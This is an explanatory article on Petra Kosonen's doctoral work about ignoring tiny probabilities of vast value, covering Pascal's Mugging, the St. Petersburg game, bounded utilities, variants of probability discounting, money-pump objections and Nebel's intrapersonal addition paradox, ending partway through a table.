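# Petra Kosonen on ignoring tiny probabilities of vast value

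## Tiny probabilities, vast payoffs and the proposal to ignore them

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose among acts whose results are uncertain. Its standard rule weighs the value of each possible result by its probability, and few people find its advice odd for ordinary risks. The advice is harder to accept when the probability is tiny and the payoff enormous, because a large enough payoff makes up for any probability above zero. Mathematicians and philosophers have asked since the early eighteenth century whether a rational agent could ignore such chances.

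Petra Kosonen is a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Stockholm University and was previously at the University of Texas at Austin. She works on ethics and decision theory. Her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), consists of six papers, whose topics are bounded utilities, possible states with zero probability, an argument in population ethics, the different ways of ignoring small probabilities, how ignoring them can leave someone open to exploitation, and the value of the far future.

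At least three of the six papers in the thesis have also appeared elsewhere. *Ethics* published the one on population ethics in 2021, a year before the thesis, as *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*. *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published the one on exploitation in April 2024 as *Probability discounting and money pumps*. The paper on the far future, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), is a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The papers on zero-probability states and on the versions of the rule seem to be available only in the thesis.

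### Expected utility and long shots

A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The expected utility of a prospect X is

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, p(o) is the probability of o in X, and u(o) is its utility, a number for how good it is. A bet that gives 10 units with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 3. On Expected Utility Theory, X is at least as good as Y exactly when EU(X) is at least as great as EU(Y).

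One argument for maximising expected value is that in the long run, over many gambles, the average gain is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected gain. Kosonen answers with a case in which Satan offers humanity a coin flip every fifty years, about 20 million times in all. Tails means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, and heads means bliss on an unimaginable number of planets, but the chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex. If the number of planets is large enough, maximising expected value requires accepting every time, though refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy. In this case at least, the long-run argument counts against maximising expected value.

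The other argument rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. The usual defence of these axioms is that people who violate them are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. One of the axioms, Continuity, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

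The best-known example in the recent literature is Pascal's Mugging, which Nick Bostrom published in 2009 after informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In Kosonen's version, a stranger asks you for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion (10^18) happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. Suppose your credence that he will deliver is one in a trillion. The offer is then worth a million happy days in expectation, so you should pay. If your credence is lower, he can promise more days.

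Some philosophers reply that your credence should fall faster than the promised payoff grows. Robin Hanson's reason is that in a world with very many people, few of them can be in a position to control the fate of all the rest. This works against a mugger who promises to save vast numbers of people, but Kosonen points out that it works less well here, because only your own life is at stake and it is less surprising to have great influence over your own future. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, also seek a solution within classical decision theory, with what they call a "many muggers" reply.

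The St. Petersburg game leaves no credence to haggle over. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and you receive $2^n, where n is the number of flips. The expected prize is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no finite sum. An agent who maximised expected money would give any finite amount to play, while Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the game's first version in 1713, thought that no sensible person would give even 20 coins. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered that extra money is worth less the more you have, which makes the expected *utility* finite. But this only helps with money. Change the prize to days of happy life and the problem may well return. Karl Menger later showed that if utilities have no upper limit, someone can always design prizes that grow quickly enough to make the expected utility infinite again.

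Both cases point to the same general result, which Kosonen calls Probability Fanaticism. For any finite good with utility u and any probability p above zero, there is some utility U so large that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. (A mirror image holds for bad outcomes.) This follows when utilities are unbounded, because some outcome then has a utility U greater than u/p, so the gamble's expected utility, pU, exceeds u.

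Fanaticism is hard to dismiss because rejecting it also has unattractive consequences. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you have one year left to live and the devil offers you ten years instead, with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years, with probability 0.999². Each deal multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts its probability by 0.1%, and each seems clearly worth taking. But after 50,000 deals, you have a probability below one in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years. To avoid this outcome, you must either turn down one of the deals, however good the payoff, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call the first option timidity, and both of the main remedies for fanaticism are forms of it.

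Fanatics have problems too. Kosonen takes one of them, a money pump, from Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. Suppose you are a fanatic with a ticket for a St. Petersburg game that has happy lives as prizes, with one extra life added to every possible prize. Whatever you win will be finite, so once you know the result you will pay $100 to swap it for a fresh play of the ordinary game. You can foresee this, so you pay $50 now to rule out the swap, even though you could have kept the ticket for free. Kosonen regards the debate over fanaticism as inconclusive.

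### Putting a ceiling on utility

The orthodox remedy in decision theory is to hold that utilities are bounded, meaning that some number M exceeds the absolute value of every outcome's utility. A chance p of even the best outcome is then worth less than pM, which approaches zero as p does. The standard axioms require such a bound. If some gamble A had infinite expected utility, then any gamble with a chance of A, however small, would also have infinite expected utility and would be better than any modest sure thing, which violates Continuity.

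A ceiling on value looks much worse as ethics. Suppose a coin flip gives a vast number of people happy lives on heads and one person a headache on tails. A second gamble gives far more people happy lives on heads and two people headaches on tails. If the value of the lives in the first gamble is already close to the ceiling, the extra lives add almost nothing, and the extra headache can make the second gamble worse than the first.

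Chapter 1 of the thesis contains a more systematic objection, which concerns what happens when one joins bounded utilities to an additive view of value. The example is Total Utilitarianism, on which one population is better than another just in case it contains more well-being in total. Total well-being has no obvious limit, because there might be arbitrarily many people. To keep utilities bounded, one has to pass the total W through a function f that always rises but eventually flattens out, and then maximise the expectation of f(W). Kosonen proves that this combination violates

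**Ex Ante Pareto:** if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, then it is better overall.

For example, let f(W) = W/(1 + W), which stays below 1 for positive totals, and suppose Alice is the only person. A safe option gives her a well-being of 1, and a risky one gives her 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability. Her expected well-being under the risky option is 1.05, so that option is better for her if she is neutral about risk. But f(1) is 0.5, while the average of f(1.6) and f(0.5) is only about 0.47. The safe option is therefore better overall by this measure, even though it is worse for the only person it affects.

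If Alice dislikes risk to just the degree that f does, she would rank these two options as f ranks them, but the problem returns in a modified case. Raising the good result of the risky option to 3 makes that option better for her even according to f, at about 0.54 against 0.5. Suppose there is also a crowd whom her choice cannot affect, with a combined well-being of 100 in the state where she would win and 0 in the state where she would lose. Her possible loss still lowers f by about 0.17, but her possible gain moves the total from 101 to 103, which raises f by only about 0.0002. The safe option is again better overall and worse for Alice, with everyone else unaffected.

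Kosonen also gives a general proof that holds whatever Alice's attitude to risk. It uses a gamble that is equally likely to add or remove the same amount of well-being. If taking the gamble were never worse overall than declining it, whatever the background total, each further step up in well-being would add at least as much social utility as the step before, so utility would have no upper bound. Likewise, if declining were never worse, utility would have no lower bound. If utility is bounded both above and below, the overall ranking must therefore disagree with Alice's at some background total.

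Violating Ex Ante Pareto is a particular problem for utilitarians who accept bounded utilities, because the principle is a premise of John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, one of the main arguments for utilitarianism. But Kosonen acknowledges that ignoring small probabilities violates the principle too. Her argument therefore removes a reason to prefer bounded utilities without giving a reason to prefer ignoring small probabilities.

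Another remedy is to set aside whatever you know will not happen and maximise expected utility over the rest. For example, you may know that the mugger will not deliver. This approach requires that you can know a lottery ticket will lose, which many epistemologists deny. It also exposes you to a money pump. Suppose ticket A pays a great prize if you guess all seven lottery numbers, and ticket B pays a modest one if you guess at least five. You know that A will lose, but you do not know this about B. You hold B, and if you get five numbers right, someone will offer you A in exchange. You would then no longer know that A will lose, so you would swap. But today you regard A as worthless, so you pay to block the offer, which means paying to keep a ticket you already own.

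### Treating small probabilities as zero

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own answer to the St. Petersburg game was that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Kosonen calls this view Probability Discounting, which is unrelated to valuing the future less than the present. Among recent defenders, Nicholas J. J. Smith argued in 2014 that a rational agent may ignore very small probabilities but need not. Bradley Monton went further in 2019, arguing that we should "discount those probabilities down to zero" (quoted in Pruss 2022, *How to discount small probabilities*).

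The proposal is to ignore tiny probabilities when making decisions, without changing what you believe. You still think the mugger might just possibly be honest, but you leave that possibility out when you decide. Kosonen objects to assigning things like the St. Petersburg game a probability of zero merely to escape a paradox, because probabilities should be based on evidence. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a reason that is based on evidence, arguing that our evidence is often too coarse to fix a determinate probability for a very improbable outcome, and that this can sometimes justify rounding the probability to zero.

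Proposed thresholds vary widely. The Comte de Buffon, the eighteenth-century naturalist, proposed 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day, a risk reasonable people usually disregard. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, which he thought would worry nobody. Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion, 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's figure, and holds that the threshold is subjective within reason, so it may differ from person to person.

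Judging how much the choice of threshold matters requires an exact rule, and the simplest is Naive Discounting. Under this rule, an agent ignores every outcome of a prospect whose probability is below a threshold t, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they again add up to one, and maximises expected utility with the result. In the St. Petersburg game, Buffon's threshold leaves the first 13 outcomes, each contributing a dollar, so an agent who cares only about expected money would pay about $13. Condorcet's threshold gives $17 and Monton's only $50. All of these are sensible prices, so the threshold hardly matters for this game.

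Where the threshold lies determines whether the mugger succeeds. An agent with a credence of one in a trillion that he will deliver keeps her money under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold but hands it over under Monton's. However, a threshold as high as Buffon's would also have her run a 1 in 20,000 risk of death for a trivial convenience. Kosonen accepts Beckstead and Thomas's general objection that no threshold rules out all and only the objectionable choices. If the threshold t lies just below 1 in 2 quadrillion and utilities are unbounded, then for any sure good, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of some finite payoff is better. Preferring that chance seems no less fanatical than making the same choice at a slightly lower probability.

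One reply is that the threshold may be vague, just as there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. Kosonen thinks this might mitigate the problem somewhat, which seems right, since there would no longer be a sharp line between two nearly equal probabilities. But a vast enough payoff would still outweigh any sure good if its probability were clearly above the vague region.

Naive Discounting also goes wrong in a much simpler case, wherever the threshold is set. One prospect gives a negligible chance of $1,000,000 and otherwise nothing, while the other gives nothing for certain. The rule ignores the possibility of winning and rescales the remaining probability to one, so it ranks the two prospects as equally good. But the first prospect is better if the money is won and no worse otherwise. The ranking therefore violates Statewise Dominance, one of the least controversial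 principles of rationality, which says that a prospect is better than another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some state.

The obvious repair is Lexical Discounting, which lets the ignored outcomes break ties. It compares prospects by Naive Discounting first, and if they come out equal, it compares their ordinary expected utilities, with every outcome included. The chance of a million is now better than getting nothing. Someone with negligible credence in the mugger still keeps their money, because keeping it wins at the first stage. But Lexical Discounting violates Statewise Dominance in more complicated cases. Both rules also presuppose some way of counting outcomes, because in a game with enough equally likely prizes, like one that Pruss describes, every prize falls below the threshold.

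## Which probabilities to ignore: outcomes, states or extremes

Naive and Lexical Discounting both start with the probability of each outcome, which depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. Kosonen's example is human extinction from an asteroid impact. You can treat extinction at any time in the next hundred years as one outcome, or you can treat extinction in each hour, such as between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055, as a separate outcome. That would give nearly 900,000 outcomes. If the total risk were 1%, spread evenly over the century, each would have a probability of about 1 in 88 million, which both Buffon and Condorcet would ignore. Naive and Lexical Discounting therefore need a non-arbitrary way to divide outcomes, which Kosonen calls the Outcome Individuation Problem.

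Kosonen's best answer is to count two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other, so that irrelevant details no longer split an outcome up. If you would be just as happy with an apple as with a dollar, getting either one is the same outcome, and you add their probabilities before comparing the sum with the threshold.

If outcomes are distinguished by preference, even a small difference in value makes two outcomes distinct. Extinction on 16 February differs slightly in value from extinction on 15 February, because people get one more day of life, so the two count as separate outcomes. If extinction on each date is improbable enough, someone could then ignore extinction however high its total risk, which Kosonen calls absurd. The prizes in Pruss's lottery also differ in value, by a dollar each, and each is improbable, so they could all be ignored too. An agent could lower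 her threshold until some outcomes count again, but this fails if every outcome has a probability of zero, as in Kosonen's example of an ideally thin dart thrown at a board on which each point yields a different utility.

Another option, proposed in the forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, is to add up the probabilities of neighbouring payoffs until each group passes the threshold. This would deal with the dart, but someone still has to decide where each group begins and ends. More radically, Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* defends a rule that doesn't use probability to decide which risks to ignore. Such a rule might avoid the problem, because splitting an event into hours makes each part less probable without necessarily making it ignorable.

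### Ignoring states of the world

One example illustrates the different versions. A random number generator returns a number from 1 to 100. Prospect A pays $10 on the numbers 1 to 50, $100 on 51 and nothing on the rest. Prospect B is the same except that it pays $100 on the number 50. B is never worse than A and sometimes better, so Statewise Dominance requires ranking B above A. For simplicity, suppose that the threshold is 0.03, which is far too high to be plausible, and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

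Lexical Discounting ranks A first. The $100 prize has a probability of 0.01 in A and 0.02 in B, so the rule ignores it in both. A is then worth (0.50/0.99) × 10, or about 5.05, and B is worth (0.49/0.98) × 10, or exactly 5. The rule would use the ordinary expected utilities, 6 for A and 6.9 for B, only to break a tie. B ranks lower because number 50 pays $100, which the rule ignores, instead of the $10 it pays in A, which the rule counts.

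State Discounting is an attempt to repair this. The agent ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, rescales the remaining probabilities, and again uses ordinary expected utility to break ties. States raise the same counting problem as outcomes, since you can describe the world in as much detail as you like. Kosonen's answer is also the same. You group together all the numbers on which the options under comparison give equally good results. But this leaves open which options to compare, and she distinguishes three versions:

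- **Pairwise State Discounting** compares two options at a time and divides up the states afresh for each pair.
- **Set-Dependent State Discounting** compares all the available options at once.
- **Baseline State Discounting** compares each option separately with the status quo, or doing nothing.

Under the pairwise version, A and B divide the numbers into four groups. Both pay $10 on 1 to 49 and nothing on 52 to 100. On 50 they pay different amounts, and on 51 both pay $100. The agent ignores 50 and 51 because each has a probability of 0.01. A and B are equal on the remaining numbers, and the tie-break puts B first, as it should. Set-Dependent State Discounting gives the same result if A and B are the only options.

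Baseline State Discounting wrongly ranks A above B. Compared with getting nothing, A has one improbable state, the number 51, while B's improbable state consists of both 50 and 51. Their values are again 5.05 and 5. The agent considers number 50 when she evaluates A but ignores it when she evaluates B, even though A and B differ only on that number.

The pairwise version has a different fault, which appears with three options. Lower the threshold to 0.02, so that a probability of exactly 0.02 still counts, and consider:

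- a long shot that pays $1,000 on the numbers 1 and 2, and otherwise nothing
- a sure $10
- a mixed option that pays $1,000 on number 1 and $1 on every other number.

The long shot beats the sure $10, because the chance of winning is just large enough to count and makes it worth $20. The sure $10 beats the mixed option, because the only improbable state in that comparison is number 1, and ignoring it leaves $10 against $1. But the mixed option beats the long shot. Both pay $1,000 on number 1, while on number 2 the long shot pays $1,000 and the mixed option pays $1, so the two numbers are separate states, each with a probability of 0.01. The agent ignores both and compares $1 with nothing. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever option she takes, she prefers another. This violates Acyclicity, the principle that if each option in a series is better than the next, the last is not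 better than the first.

Set-Dependent State Discounting avoids the circular ranking when all three options are available. It treats numbers 1 and 2 as separate states and ignores both, so it ranks the sure $10 first, the mixed option second and the long shot last. But if you remove the mixed option, which the agent would not have chosen, numbers 1 and 2 merge into one state that is too probable to ignore, and she switches from the sure $10 to the long shot. It is hard to see why an option she rejects should determine which risks she may ignore.

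Neither version reliably ranks B above A, either. Suppose the threshold is 0.03 again, but the prizes now depend on two separate coins that can land on their edges. A pays $10 if the first coin lands heads (0.50), nothing if it lands tails (0.49) and $100 if it lands on its edge (0.01). B pays the same prizes on the second coin, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The chances of each prize are the same as before, but any state in which a coin lands on its edge has a probability of at most 0.01, so the agent ignores all such states. That leaves four combinations of heads and tails, in which the first coin is slightly more likely than the second to land heads. She therefore ranks A above B, with an expected payoff of $5.05 against $5.

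This violates Stochastic Dominance, which compares prospects only by their probabilities. Under this principle, one prospect is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. A and B both have a 0.51 chance of paying at least $10, but B has twice A's chance of paying $100.

Monton replies to such objections that expected utility theory also violates Statewise Dominance. It does so when a better outcome occurs only in a possible state with a probability of zero, such as the dart landing on one exact point. But this defence is limited, since number 50 has a probability of one in a hundred, not zero. A defender could also discard every dominated option first and then apply one of these rules to the rest. Kosonen finds this ad hoc, though she allows that some people may accept it because it fits intuition better.

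### Ignoring the extremes

Pruss considers a more charitable reading of the original proposal, on which you keep ignoring possibilities until their total probability reaches the threshold. He objects that this doesn't settle which possibilities to ignore first. Kosonen's two most plausible versions both start at the extremes.

Kosonen credits Tail Discounting to Beckstead and Thomas. The agent orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, removes probability equal to the threshold from each end, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With a threshold of 0.03, the agent removes the 0.01 chance of $100 and 0.02 of the chance of $10 from the top of A, and the 0.02 chance of $100 and 0.01 of the chance of $10 from the top of B. Both are left with a 0.48 chance of $10 out of a total of 0.94, so both are worth about 5.1, and the agent chooses B on the tie-break.

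This also solves the individuation problem, because splitting an outcome into finer ones doesn't change the order from worst to best. Pruss's lottery isn't a problem either, because trimming equal amounts from both ends of an evenly spread range of prizes leaves the average unchanged.

Stochastic Discounting calculates a prospect's value in steps. It first multiplies the smallest gain by the probability of gaining at least that much. It then takes the difference between that gain and the next larger one, multiplies it by the probability of gaining at least the larger amount, and adds the result. It continues until that probability falls below the threshold. Losses work the same way. A and B each have a 0.51 chance of at least $10, which contributes 5.1, and the next step for both is too improbable to count. They tie at 5.1, and B wins on the tie-break.

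| Version | One random number | Two coins |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A | A |
| Baseline State | A | A |
| Pairwise and Set-Dependent State | B | A |
| Tail | B | B |
| Stochastic | B | B |

Stochastic Discounting measures gains and losses from an objective zero point of value in its absolutist form and from the status quo in its baseline form. Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and you must choose between a sure $1 and a gamble that gains $10 but has a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000. If you have no money, you should ignore the possible loss and gamble under either form. If you already have $2,000, you should take the sure dollar under the absolutist form. Losing would still leave you with $1,000, which is not an extreme outcome because you are certain to end up with at least that much.

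For a similar reason, the absolutist form and Tail Discounting may both imply that you should pay Pascal's mugger. If you think you have a non-negligible chance of going to Heaven, a thousand quadrillion happy days is not an extreme outcome for you, so neither view discounts his offer. The baseline form ignores it, because the extra happiness that paying would bring you is still very improbable. This is closer to what people originally wanted from Probability Discounting. However, Kosonen notes that a result by Hayden Wilkinson implies that the baseline form must violate Stochastic Dominance in some other case, even though it handles A and B correctly.

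### Independence and the money pump

Any rule that departs from expected utility theory must break at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. In both the thesis and the 2024 journal article on money pumps, Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities breaks two of them, Continuity and Independence.

Continuity fails because of the sharp jump at the threshold. Suppose you use Stochastic Discounting with a threshold of 0.03 and hold a 2.999% chance of $1,000. You treat it as worth practically nothing, so you would pay $20 to raise the chance to 3%. Someone could charge you the same $20 for an increase as small as they liked. Kosonen finds this only moderately worrying, because you at least get a slightly better chance for your money.

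Independence says that if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, as long as what you get otherwise is the same. All the versions violate it, because a chance that counts on its own may become small enough to ignore when it is part of a larger gamble. For example, suppose you ignore probabilities below 0.03, and a one-in-three chance of $1,000 is better than a sure $10. If you get your choice only when some event with a probability of 0.06 occurs, the chance of $1,000 falls to 0.02, which you ignore, while the chance of $10 is 0.06, which you don't, so you now prefer the $10.

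Perhaps a defender could live with that. It is much harder to accept what happens with losses. Getting nothing for certain is clearly better than a coin flip between winning $1 and losing $1,000,000. Give each of these a probability of 0.02, with a sure $1 otherwise, and the result is two mixtures:

- The safe mixture gives a 0.98 chance of $1 and a 0.02 chance of nothing.
- The risky mixture gives a 0.99 chance of $1 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000,000.

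With a threshold of 0.02, Stochastic Discounting ignores the loss and ranks the risky mixture first, by 0.99 to 0.98. Tail Discounting does the same with a threshold of 0.01, by 1 to about 0.99. Both rankings would stay the same if the loss were a billion dollars, or something worse than any loss of money.

Kosonen turns this into a money pump. You start with the risky mixture, which gives you $1 unless a certain event occurs, in which case you face the coin flip. Before you learn whether the event has occurred, someone offers to replace your mixture with an identical one for half a cent. If you refuse and the event occurs, they will offer to cancel the coin flip, leaving you with nothing. If you pay, they won't make this second offer. You know that you would accept it, so refusing to pay now in effect gives you the safe mixture, which is worth 0.98 under Stochastic Discounting. Paying gives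 you the risky mixture less half a cent, which is worth about 0.985 by the same rule, so you pay. But you could have kept the risky mixture for free by refusing both offers, and you would have been half a cent better off whatever happened.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book that Kosonen draws on, Johan Gustafsson requires that the victim know the whole decision problem in advance, and here you do. You might object that you never had the option of keeping the risky mixture for free, because you were bound to accept the later offer. Kosonen replies that the argument is against your preferences, and that those preferences are why you couldn't keep the mixture for free.

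The baseline form of Stochastic Discounting partly avoids the problem. If you already own the risky mixture and measure gains and losses from it, swapping it for the safe one gives you a 0.01 chance of being $1,000,000 better off and a 0.01 chance of being $1 worse off. You ignore both, and the tie-break favours the safe mixture. But the problem remains if someone offers you the risky mixture when you don't yet own it.

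The sum is small, and it shrinks as the threshold gets lower. With Monton's threshold and the same prizes, you would pay less than a trillionth of a cent. Larger prizes would raise the sum, but the preference for the risky mixture is the more serious problem, and it remains even if nobody exploits it.

### Sticking to a plan

People who reject Independence usually answer this problem with Resolute Choice, the policy of making a plan and carrying it out as long as nothing unexpected happens. A resolute agent would decide at the start to refuse both offers, so she would keep the risky mixture and pay nothing.

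Kosonen rejects this because of what the agent must do if the event occurs. The agent then faces a coin flip that will either win her $1 or cost her $1,000,000. Someone offers to cancel it for free, and her plan requires her to refuse. A defender can say that being resolute means sticking to a plan even when it requires choices that would be unreasonable on their own. Kosonen replies that this choice is unreasonable even as part of a plan. The loss can be as large as you like, and its probability after the event can be well above one half. With a threshold of 0.02, Stochastic Discounting would still rank the risky mixture first if its chance of loss were 0.019. Once the event had occurred, the agent would be 95% likely to suffer the loss, and she would still have to refuse the offer.

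This is why the pump should trouble even people who already doubt Independence. Many doubt it because of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which common and seemingly sensible preferences violate the axiom. They can often avoid exploitation by using Resolute Choice, without doing anything so extreme.

Other policies can be exploited too. An agent who takes whatever looks best at each moment will refuse to pay the half-cent, but an exploiter can use a reversed version of the pump against her. She could instead adopt a rule against paying for a plan that she could have for less. This protects her only if the two plans are otherwise identical, so an exploiter can get around it by changing one of the probabilities very slightly.

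Kosonen also has an argument that doesn't involve exploitation. Suppose you could decide now, for free, whether to accept the cancellation if the event occurs. Both Tail and Stochastic Discounting tell you to commit to refusing it, which means locking in the coin flip over getting nothing. She considers this irrational, but acknowledges that calling it so may assume what she set out to prove, since locking in the coin flip is just a way of choosing the risky mixture over the safe one. This reply has some logical force, but the defender must still say that a slightly better chance of winning a dollar is worth a one-in-a-hundred risk of losing a million.

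## Chances for one person and for many: the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox

Even if you ignore a one-in-a-billion chance for one person, you may be unable to ignore it when a great many people each have that chance. Kosonen uses this to answer an argument in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The argument is for what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. According to this conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

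Total Utilitarianism implies this conclusion. Ten billion lives at a well-being level of 100 add up to one trillion units, while ten trillion lives at level 2 add up to twenty trillion. People who find this unacceptable often hold that excellent lives are superior to mediocre ones, in the sense that some number of excellent lives is better than any number of mediocre lives. Parfit's version is perfectionism, on which a change that involves losing one of the best things in life is bad overall, however large its benefits.

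### Nebel's two stages

In *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2019), Jacob Nebel argues for the Repugnant Conclusion in two stages. He considers the argument a paradox rather than a proof because he can't accept its conclusion.

The first stage concerns a couple who plan to conceive a child from a single sperm and a single egg. Only one possible person, Sally, could come from them. The couple have three options, and how each one turns out may depend on a state of the world they can't control. The well-being levels here are only illustrative:

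| Option | State 1 (probability p) | State 2 (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Sally never exists |
| A+ | 101 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | 2 |

A+ seems better for Sally than A. She is better off in the state where she would have existed anyway, and in the other state she gets a life worth living. Nebel calls this the Probable Addition Principle. But if p is one in a googolplex, Z seems better for her than A+, because A+ almost certainly gives her the worse of two mediocre lives. He calls this Minimal Prudence. If Z is better for Sally than A+, and A+ is better for her than A, then Z is better for her than A. So a guaranteed mediocre life is better for a person than a small enough chance of an excellent life if she would otherwise not exist.

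This is the Intrapersonal Repugnant Conclusion, and Nebel doesn't find it repugnant. A perfectionist could resist it by preferring A+ to Z however small p is, but Nebel thinks this would be an absurdly reckless decision theory.

The second stage extends the result to populations. Suppose, unrealistically, that a one-in-three chance of an excellent life is worse for a person than a guaranteed mediocre one. In one outcome, only Ann exists, with an excellent life; in another, only Bob, Cat and Dan exist, with mediocre lives. Nebel compares both outcomes with a lottery that creates exactly one of Bob, Cat and Dan, each with a one-in-three chance, and gives that person an excellent life. The lottery is as good as creating Ann, since one person gets an excellent life either way and the lottery favours nobody. But a guaranteed mediocre life is better for each of Bob, Cat and Dan than the lottery.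 He infers that the three mediocre lives are better overall than the lottery, and therefore better than Ann's excellent life.

The same reasoning applies to smaller chances. If one in a million is small enough, then ten quadrillion mediocre lives are better than ten billion excellent ones.

The step from "better for each" to "better overall" relies on **Weak Pareto for Equal Risk**, the principle that if one egalitarian prospect is better than another for everyone who might exist in either, it is better overall. A prospect is egalitarian if everyone who might exist has the same chances and everyone who does exist ends up equally well off.

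Nebel supports this principle by induction on the number of people. If only one person might exist and X is better than Y for her, then X is better, because there is nobody else to consider. Nebel then assumes that the principle holds for any n possible people and adds one more for whom X is also better. Her interests don't conflict with anyone's, and there is no inequality to object to, so it is hard to see how she could stop X from being better overall. Anyone who rejects the principle must therefore say that it fails for a single person or that adding one person can make it fail.

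### Why one more person can matter

Kosonen accepts both principles of the first stage. A discounter can easily accept Minimal Prudence, because ignoring state 1 leaves a choice between level 1 and level 2. But she rejects the inductive step.

Suppose n couples each choose between A and Z, and their gambles are independent. If they all choose A, the chance that at least one child gets an excellent life is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n. For example, let p be one in a billion and the threshold be one in a million. The chance of at least one excellent life is about 0.9999995 in a million with 1,000 couples, just below the threshold, and about 1.001 in a million with 1,001 couples, just above it.

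With 1,000 couples, a discounter ignores the chance that any child gets an excellent life, and ranks 1,000 certain mediocre lives above the gambles. If another couple is added, each child's chance is still negligible, so a certain mediocre life is still better for each of them. But the chance that *some* child gets an excellent life is now large enough to count. If that chance is worth more than 1,001 mediocre lives, the gambles are better overall although they are worse for every child. Weak Pareto for Equal Risk then holds for 1,000 possible people but fails for 1,001. Nebel had asked what relation between the extra person and the others could make this difference, and Kosonen answers that their chances add up.

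A total utilitarian who ignores small probabilities will also reject the inductive step, even without believing that excellent lives are superior, if the excellent life is good enough. In this illustration, the excellent life would have to be about a billion times as good as a mediocre one.

Kosonen concedes that discounting may already cause trouble at the first stage of Nebel's argument. If Sally's parents ignore state 1, then A offers her only non-existence, and the Probable Addition Principle can't be used to compare it with A+. Discounting also affects Kosonen's own reply, because her claim that Z is better for each child than a negligible chance of an excellent life then amounts to saying that existing is better for a person than never existing. Many philosophers deny this. If they are right, Nebel's argument may fail before it reaches whole populations.

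But Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, rebuilds the argument, replacing the Probable Addition Principle with the claim that a chance of a good life is better for you than a chance of a bad life, if you otherwise never exist. Francis concludes that the only serious option for opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion is to reject Weak Pareto for Equal Risk, unless they refuse to compare prospects that give people different chances of existing.

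Kosonen also concedes that the chances in Nebel's second stage are not independent. It is certain that exactly one of Bob, Cat and Dan will get an excellent life, so the collective chance does not cross the threshold at any number of people. She still thinks her example removes the support for the inductive step. The mismatch between individual and collective chances is even larger in the lottery, where, with enough people, each person's chance is negligible but it is certain that someone will get an excellent life.

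### A small chance against any number of mediocre lives

To block the Repugnant Conclusion in general, Kosonen needs the chance of an excellent life to outweigh far more than 1,001 mediocre lives. She relies on **Risky Non-Repugnance**, the principle that if q is the smallest probability we should not ignore, then a probability q of at least one excellent life is better than the certainty of any number of mediocre lives.

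This looks implausible if q is very small. With a threshold of one in a trillion, you would have to prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single excellent life to a trillion trillion mediocre lives.

Kosonen replies that the principle seems acceptable in some cases. A chance q of an excellent life does seem better than any number of ten-second lives that each contain one barely positive emotion. This reply is less convincing for Nebel's mediocre lives, which are drab but still whole human lives. She adds that q may be higher than one in a trillion and is by definition a probability worth taking seriously. That is true, but a chance can be worth taking seriously without outweighing everything it is compared with.

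Her better defence is that the alternatives are also bad. If we maximise expected total well-being, then for any number of excellent lives we could have for certain, there is a better gamble that creates many terrible lives for certain and adds only a small chance of a vast number of barely good ones. Risky Non-Repugnance seems mild by comparison, although Kosonen grants that views which imply it may have worse consequences in other cases.

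Mitchell Barrington (2022), in *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, argues that they do. He sets the threshold at one in a million and counts a life as great from level 80 upwards. A discounter who accepts superiority prefers a one-in-a-million chance of a great life to a certain mediocre one. Barrington then changes the two options little by little, in ways that never affect this preference:

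- He gives the safe option a chance of a great life just below one in a million, which she ignores.
- He raises the mediocre life to just below level 80, which makes no difference because it still isn't great.
- He puts a life at level 100 ("heaven") under the safe option and one at level −100 ("hell") under the gamble in the state she ignores.
- He replaces non-existence under the gamble with hell, which she disregards because she cares first about the chance of a great life.
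- He adds many more states like the one she ignores, until there are a million of them.

The final choice is this:

| Probability | Gamble | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 80 | Just below 80 |
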